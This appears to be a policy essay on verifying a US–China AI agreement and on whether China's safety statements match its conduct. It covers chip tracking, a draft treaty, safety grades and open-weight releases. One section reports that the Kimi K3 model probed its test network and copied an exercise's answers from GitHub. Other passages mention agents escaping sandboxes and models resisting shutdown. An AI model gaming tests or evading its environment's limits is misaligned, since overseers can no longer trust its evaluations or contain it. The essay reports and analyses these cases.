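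China's clearest official reaction to a verification technology came on 31 July 2025, when the cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said American experts had called Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely already mature. It also cited American lawmakers' demands for location tracking, apparently referring to the proposed Chip Security Act, as Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) notes. Nvidia denied having any "backdoors", Tang (2025) reports in *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*.

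The American proposal was one-sided, so China's opposition to it does not show that China rejects all verification through chips. Washington would have learned where China's chips were and told Beijing nothing about its own. Remote shutdown would have been even worse from China's point of view, because a foreign government could have used it during a crisis over Taiwan. Ansari thinks many states would object to giving anyone that power. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties' approval before a verification device can also enforce a rule.

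China has accepted intrusive checks on chemical weapons. It was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since received hundreds of inspections, including at ordinary chemical plants. It had good reasons to join, because the inspections apply to its rivals too and the convention requires Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army left in China during the Second World War.

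Even so, China was wary of challenge inspections, which a member can demand at short notice at any suspected site. When it signed the convention, it declared that states should not abuse these inspections to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

Beijing has been much less open about nuclear weapons. The IAEA inspects some of China's civilian nuclear sites, but China does not publish the size of its arsenal and stopped reporting its civilian plutonium stocks to the agency after 2017. It refused to join American–Russian arms control talks, and in 2024 it suspended its own arms control talks with Washington because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese officials say the United States and Russia, which have by far the largest arsenals, should cut theirs first. A smaller nuclear power also has a practical reason for secrecy,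 because an enemy that knows where its weapons are might be able to destroy them.

AI resembles both the chemical and nuclear cases. Private companies do most of the work, as in the chemical industry, and an international body could inspect them routinely. But China is well behind the United States in computing power, as it is in nuclear weapons. A full chip register would show the size of that gap in detail, and might also show how many American chips had reached China in breach of export controls.

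China would probably be most willing to accept reciprocal checks, run by a body in which it had a say, at data centres that both sides had listed in advance. The hardest measures for it to accept would be tracking or shutdown features in American chips and surprise visits to military sites. This is a guess based on China's behaviour with other technologies, since no senior Chinese official is known to have offered any inspection of frontier AI.

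### Western reluctance

Western governments share many of these worries, starting with trade secrets. An inspector who sees a laboratory's training code could learn methods that cost billions of dollars to develop, and a model's weights are valuable enough that a foreign intelligence service might try to steal them. American companies that already accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors.

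Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI chips, and even a count of the chips or a record of their electricity use could reveal something about secret work. A state can do forbidden training at classified sites if a treaty exempts them, but the armed forces and agencies will probably oppose a treaty that includes them.

The US Constitution adds some obstacles. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, so officials may need a warrant if a company refuses to let inspectors in. If the government moved privately owned chips to monitored sites, it might have to compensate the owners under the Fifth Amendment. A ban on publishing AI research would raise free speech questions under the First Amendment. The United States has classified privately developed nuclear weapons research since 1946, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. A treaty also needs the support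 of two-thirds of the Senate.

The United States has as mixed a record on inspections as China. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Congress's implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft verification system for biological weapons, partly to protect business secrets and its own biodefence work. Donald Trump has since spoken in favour of using AI to verify the ban on biological weapons, according to Concordia AI.

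European governments also have companies and military secrets to protect. The EU's AI Office can already examine models sold in Europe, but European governments would find it much harder to let Chinese inspectors do the same in Paris. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on companies' goodwill, which it could lose if they thought it would share their secrets with foreign inspectors.

Suspicion of the other side is also an argument for verification. In an interview that Cankaya and colleagues quote, JD Vance said he didn't know whether to pause dangerous AI because China might not pause too. Reliable checks would show whether China had paused, though he would still have to decide whether a pause was a good idea.

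### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's November 2025 draft shows how demanding full verification could be. Scher and colleagues would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one-hundredth of the limit in the example. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would not be controlled. Further training of existing models could use up to 10²³ operations.

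Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Governments would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors, cameras and sensors would monitor how owners used the chips, and owners would have to switch off any whose use nobody could verify. The limit of 16 is meant to slow down anyone who cheats. By the authors' estimate, a group that size could do 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

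The draft also has rules for suspected violations. Members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and a state would have to let challenge inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, a challenge inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on satellites, spies and defectors, although a refusal would be suspicious.

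Finding small clusters is the most serious technical problem. Satellites can reliably detect clusters of 10,000 H100s, but that is about 600 times the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues admit that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They rely on domestic police, accompanied by foreign inspectors, to search sales records. That could work against a company hiding chips from its government, but it would be much less effective if the government itself were hiding them.

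Critics can also object to how much the draft would restrict. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ operations, so the limit would stop much ordinary commercial development as well as the most dangerous projects. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms and chips, because otherwise its limits would soon lose their effect. Governments would then have to interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but they think a company or state that controlled superintelligence would be far more dangerous to freedom.

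Other countries may resent the veto that the draft gives the United States and China. The authors reply that no agreement can work without both, and that the council could add members later. They acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to accept the draft now, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building.

One of the draft's assumptions has weakened. Scher and colleagues focused on training partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that verification would become harder, perhaps impossible, if governments waited until models could. By September 2026, TC260 was describing AI as "self-accelerating", and agents had already escaped from their test environments. A treaty negotiated now would probably have to monitor how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones.

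Under a narrower agreement, the two governments could begin by listing their largest data centres, trying out Cankaya and colleagues' device at one centre in each country, and letting neutral testers check a few models for attempts to disable shutdown controls. These steps would show whether the equipment worked and whether each side could protect its secrets, but they would not stop a secret project. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing such methods by using them to enforce American export controls. That might be the quickest way for engineers to start, but it would lead Beijing to associate verification with the controls it most wants to end.

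## Does China's conduct match its statements?

Foreign inspectors are unlikely to gain access to Chinese AI laboratories soon, so outsiders have to judge China's intentions mainly by what it does at home. This section judges a government's credibility by how well its stated concern matches what it is willing to give up to act on it, since a government that did not care about AI safety could still give speeches about it.

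Invented numbers can illustrate why blocking a profitable model would be stronger evidence of sincerity than a public warning. Suppose a government that sincerely fears loss of control has a 90% chance of warning about it publicly, and one that only wants influence has an 80% chance. A warning then multiplies the odds of sincerity by 90/80, or about 1.1. Suppose also that the sincere government has a 30% chance of blocking a profitable model on those grounds, and the other a 3% chance. Blocking one would multiply the odds by ten. Blocking none would multiply them by 70/97, or about 0.7, so inaction is only weak evidence against sincerity.

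### Three readings of Chinese motives

Some observers think China's concern about AI risks is real and growing. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writes that Chinese policymakers are paying attention to the risks even though Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering". Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that the scientists are sincere. It reasons that their warnings are unlikely to be meant to deceive foreigners, because most are in Chinese, often made in speeches to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. The post concedes that some experts may speak up mainly to look like farsighted members of a global elite.

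Others see China's engagement as a bid for influence. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that the spread of Chinese standards would help Chinese companies export their models and would raise American companies' costs. They say Beijing has so far viewed model safety primarily as a matter of regime security, and that it gains diplomatically even if its engagement is mostly a performance.

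Relief from American controls would be another benefit for China. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that export controls and trade blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main Chinese grievance. Several people told Asia Society that American limits on computing power harm safety by leaving labs with less capacity for testing.

A third reading is that both motives are at work and their strength varies by agency. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) comes close to this view in its study of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It concludes that the government probably backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions, whereas the experts who promoted it had long warned about catastrophic risks. Xiaomeng Lu leaves the question open in DigiChina's forum, calling the recent change in Beijing's posture meaningful but saying it could be "strategic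 or opportunistic".

The readings lead to different expectations.

| If the concern is | Safety testing | Open-weight models | Dealings with Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and growing | Stricter tests for loss of control, even when they delay products | The state holds back some models because of what they can do | Safety offers without a price attached |
| A bid for influence and relief | More statements than tests | Releases continue while they win users, and any limits protect valuable technology | Safety as an argument for more chips |
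| Both, varying by agency | Technical bodies test while economic ministries promote growth | Agencies pull in different directions | The message depends on who is speaking |

### What Chinese developers do

The latest broad comparison is *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risks. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The table shows the companies' grades overall and in three of the six categories. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for identifying and limiting the dangers of its models.

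| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, and none scored above D- for its safety framework. Two had also slipped since the previous winter, Z.ai from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F. OpenAI and xAI slipped too, so the decline was not limited to Chinese companies.

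These grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication without publishing the results, and Axios reports that neither it nor Alibaba answered the institute's survey. But secrecy can't fully explain the grades, because Z.ai, which did not ignore the survey, scored 0.88, almost the same as Alibaba's 0.87.

Z.ai and Alibaba did better on current harms, where they beat Meta and xAI. This roughly fits Chinese law, which demands a great deal on content and little on dangerous capabilities. Asia Society found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. The shortage of chips may explain why they run fewer tests, but not why their safety frameworks are weak, because writing down when they would stop a project takes hardly any computing power.

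AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the voluntary Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. Chinese companies also made safety commitments at home, which they renewed and slightly expanded in July 2025, but DeepSeek did not join the renewal. Concordia AI reports that thirteen companies have signed separate commitments on AI agents.

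The best Chinese work on loss of control comes from Shanghai AI Lab, which is state-backed. In 2025, the lab and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) then assessed models for strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, as well as cyberattacks and manipulation. This work involved a modest sacrifice, since the staff and computers could have been used to build products instead.

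The scientists Logogram profiles differ in the same way. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab, says safety should advance as fast as capability, and his laboratory does some of the country's best testing for dangerous abilities. Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 open letter in support of a six-month pause in training the largest models, but the Beijing academy he chairs has produced little safety research.

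Thorbecke reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has put his name to a paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". This is a plain admission from a developer, but such a warning is easy to make in a technical paper, and DeepSeek's failing grade for risk assessment suggests the company has told outsiders little about how it acts on the warning.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks that worried Americans. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged a need for balance. This is a poor argument for going faster, because the first serious failure might cause severe harm, although Xu may be right that developers take dangers more seriously after seeing them in their own models. Huawei also sells AI chips, so it would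 benefit commercially from faster development.

Some signs of change appeared in autumn 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had a new safety department, and that DeepSeek was working to stop agents from gaming their rewards. All three are consistent with growing concern about safety, but also with ordinary commercial prudence, since customers don't want agents that cheat.

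### What independent tests have found

Most independent tests of Chinese models measure how easily people can misuse them, which is only part of loss of control. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, published risk ratings for 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated two high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one controllable. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, according to Concordia AI, and the models resisted malicious requests to rewrite code only 53.7% of the time.

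A state think tank published embarrassing findings about China's leading companies, which is evidence that China's statements are sincere. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the think tank's reported results are anonymous, so buyers can't tell which models did badly and developers feel less pressure to improve.

Concordia AI's *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* compared models from 15 developers around the world in late 2025. Only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT families consistently scored above 80 for safeguards. No Chinese family did, and neither did Google's. Honesty is more directly relevant to loss of control, because a dishonest model may hide its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 for honesty, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI reported that by May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving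 while safety against loss of control stagnated.

In July 2026, British and American government testers jointly examined Kimi K3. CAISI (2026), the American centre, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks on software. It was much less capable than the best American models. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest American models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

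The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't compare the models' safeguards.

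### The Kimi K3 incident

An American company, Frontier Security, tested Kimi K3 using free software from Britain's AI Security Institute. News reports in August that the model had escaped from a British government sandbox were therefore only partly right. *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, describes what happened.

Kimi K3 was supposed to solve a hacking exercise without outside help. It probed the network and found that most websites were blocked but GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was still open for software maintenance. It used an ordinary command to download the exercise's files from GitHub and read the answers in them. It did not break into anyone's computer.

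Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said the model lacked guardrails and called it "a very good hacking model", according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The British institute called the company's account "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users have to configure the software for their own tests, which Frontier Security had done wrongly. Frontier Security replied that it had used the default settings.

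Both could be partly right. The settings allowed the access, and the model used it to get answers it was not meant to have. The agent did pursue a goal in a way its operators did not want, but this was much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face. It also provides little evidence about Kimi K3's hacking ability, since copying an answer key takes no hacking skill.

Moonshot's conduct was mixed. In its technical report of 27 July, it had warned that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may try to cheat for rewards. After agents repeatedly crashed the systems in its early experiments, Moonshot moved them into better-isolated virtual machines. The stronger isolation also let it give them more freedom to explore, as it wanted. But Moonshot declined to comment when the Chinese newspaper asked about Frontier Security's test, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta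 had disclosed more serious incidents of their own. An incident channel between governments would depend on companies routinely disclosing incidents, and Moonshot gave little sign here of doing so.

### The think tank's ranking and CnAISDA

The academy that tested the coding models also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in November 2025. It judged risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence scored very high on severity but low on the other two. Chatbot data leaks ranked higher because they were already happening, although they do far less damage. The academy still advised long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

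This way of ranking can give too little weight to unlikely but severe harms. Suppose a data leak has a 50% chance and would do 10 units of harm, while a loss of control has a 1% chance and would do 10,000. The expected harm is 5 units from the leak and 100 from the loss of control, so the unlikely event deserves more attention. The academy could reply that nobody knows the real numbers, and that officials can do more about a problem they can already study.

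The academy is not known to have revised the ranking, but it now tests models for deception and loss of control, and has found some that would attack real systems. Under its own method, such findings should raise the priority of loss of control, because they indicate that the danger is more likely and the technology more mature. Concordia AI reports that China's AI regulator had also drawn attention to loss of control by September 2026.

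CnAISDA has a more diplomatic job, representing Chinese institutions abroad and bringing experts together. Its founders presented it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the Shanghai conference, and Chinese companies renewed their safety commitments under its name. It can't order a company to submit a model or delay a release.

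The Carnegie Endowment suggested judging CnAISDA's domestic influence by how seriously top leaders took frontier safety at the 2025 conference and whether concrete commitments followed. Premier Li Qiang spoke about control that year, and Xi raised loss of control at the 2026 conference, but the commitments grew only slightly. CnAISDA's existence therefore fits any of the three readings, since a country would need such a body whether it wanted a place in international discussions or feared losing control.

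### Open-weight release

Releasing a model's weights is the hardest test of China's position. The safety committee's remedies for loss of control include circuit breakers and one-click shutdown, which work only while someone responsible is operating the model. People who download the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that Kimi had curbed cyber offence, but later fixes cannot change the copies of the original model that people already have.

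Open weights also make one step in the most worrying scenario easier. To copy itself elsewhere, an agent built on a closed model would have to steal its own weights, whereas one built on Kimi K3 could download them. The agent would still need hardware that could run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes and fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost more than half a million dollars in total. That is far too large for a laptop, though criminals could rent the chips.

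The case for openness is also strong. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that openness can support transparency and innovation, although it makes it harder to control how models are modified and used. Outside researchers can examine an open model without the developer's permission, and the supplier can't cut off anyone who has downloaded it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that better technical safeguards, new standards and a more prepared society could reduce the danger.

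China also has self-interested reasons to favour open models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that openness wins goodwill, investors and talent. Chinese companies also lack the chips to serve many users while training the next model, and open weights let users run the models on their own chips. The Jamestown Foundation adds that open models widen the market for Chinese chips and spread Chinese technical standards. Companies weigh these gains against lost revenue. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, a visitor to Moonshot heard that its researchers favoured openness while its marketing team wanted the income from a closed model.

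Beijing began considering limits on foreign access to Chinese companies' best AI models in July 2026. The commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss options that included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Shortly afterwards, Xi told the Shanghai conference to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" and, in the same speech, warned of losing control of AI.

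Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, four days after the British and American testers reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. If Chinese officials had any objection, it did not prevent the release. They may reasonably have thought the danger small, because American models were much more capable. But the release could not be reversed if that judgement proved wrong.

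The draft export controls of 16 October were Beijing's most concrete move. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says they would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Because these categories depend on what data a model was trained on and what an agent is used for, a model would not be covered simply for disabling its shutdown script.

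Analysts quoted by the paper said the export controls would protect national security and prevent an outflow of core technology. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes them as routine and not aimed at any particular country. The controls exempt models that foreigners use online. This exemption would fit a safety policy, because the developer can still cut off a dangerous user, but it would fit equally well with a plan to sell AI without revealing how it works. Concordia AI concluded that the controls would not end open-weight releases.

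### The same test for the United States and the European Union

The US government's conduct does not match its statements either, since it evaluates frontier models for danger only if their developers agree. American officials warn about dangerous Chinese open models but, according to Özcan and colleagues, see advanced American open models as a geopolitical asset. Axios reported in July that AI companies were retreating from safety pledges as their models grew more capable.

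However, the United States blocked foreign use of Anthropic's models in June, which kept an American company from selling its best products abroad. China is not known to have taken a similarly costly step. The US motive was security rather than concern about losing control of AI, so the block does not show that Washington shares China's stated fear.

The EU has accepted more lasting burdens through the AI Act, whose duties on frontier developers explicitly cover loss of control. But it has postponed other parts of the law, and it promotes open models without having dealt with many of their risks, as Özcan and colleagues complain. France's Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, got the lowest overall score in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, below DeepSeek. A weak safety record alone therefore doesn't prove that a government's concern is insincere.

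### Which evidence separates the readings

Much of the evidence fits all three readings. Xi's warning, CnAISDA, WAICO and the safety committee's latest framework would each be useful to a frightened government and to an ambitious one. The framework also came out in English, which Thorbecke takes as a clear sign that it was aimed partly at Western readers.

China's safety talk seems to be more than a bid for influence, because Chinese institutions also raise safety concerns with Chinese audiences. The government's own think tank has reported that most of the country's leading coding models carry medium or high risks, and the government has funded tests for self-replication. *Superintelligence development* (Jin, 2026) presents an interview in which the scientist Zeng Yi told a commentator from the Party's main newspaper that it was better to "slow down a bit" for safety. A government that was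 merely performing would have little reason to support such research or need such an interview.

Several facts count against the view that concern is growing throughout the state. Developers' grades fell in 2026, Kimi K3's weights were released after an official warning from abroad, and the first serious proposal for export limits concerned secrets rather than dangerous behaviour. Beijing is also not known to have stopped any model because people might lose control of it. This absence is only moderate evidence by the earlier calculation, and it would be weaker still if Chinese officials believed that their models were not yet dangerous enough to stop.

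The third reading, "both", fits best. Technical bodies under the industry ministry and the cyberspace regulator have been testing for loss of control and writing it into their guidance, while the commerce ministry has concentrated on keeping valuable technology in China. Almost any fact would be consistent with "both", but the evidence gives it some support because the agencies' actions differ in line with their responsibilities. The people in China who seem most worried about loss of control are mostly those who study and test AI, and they do not decide which models China releases.
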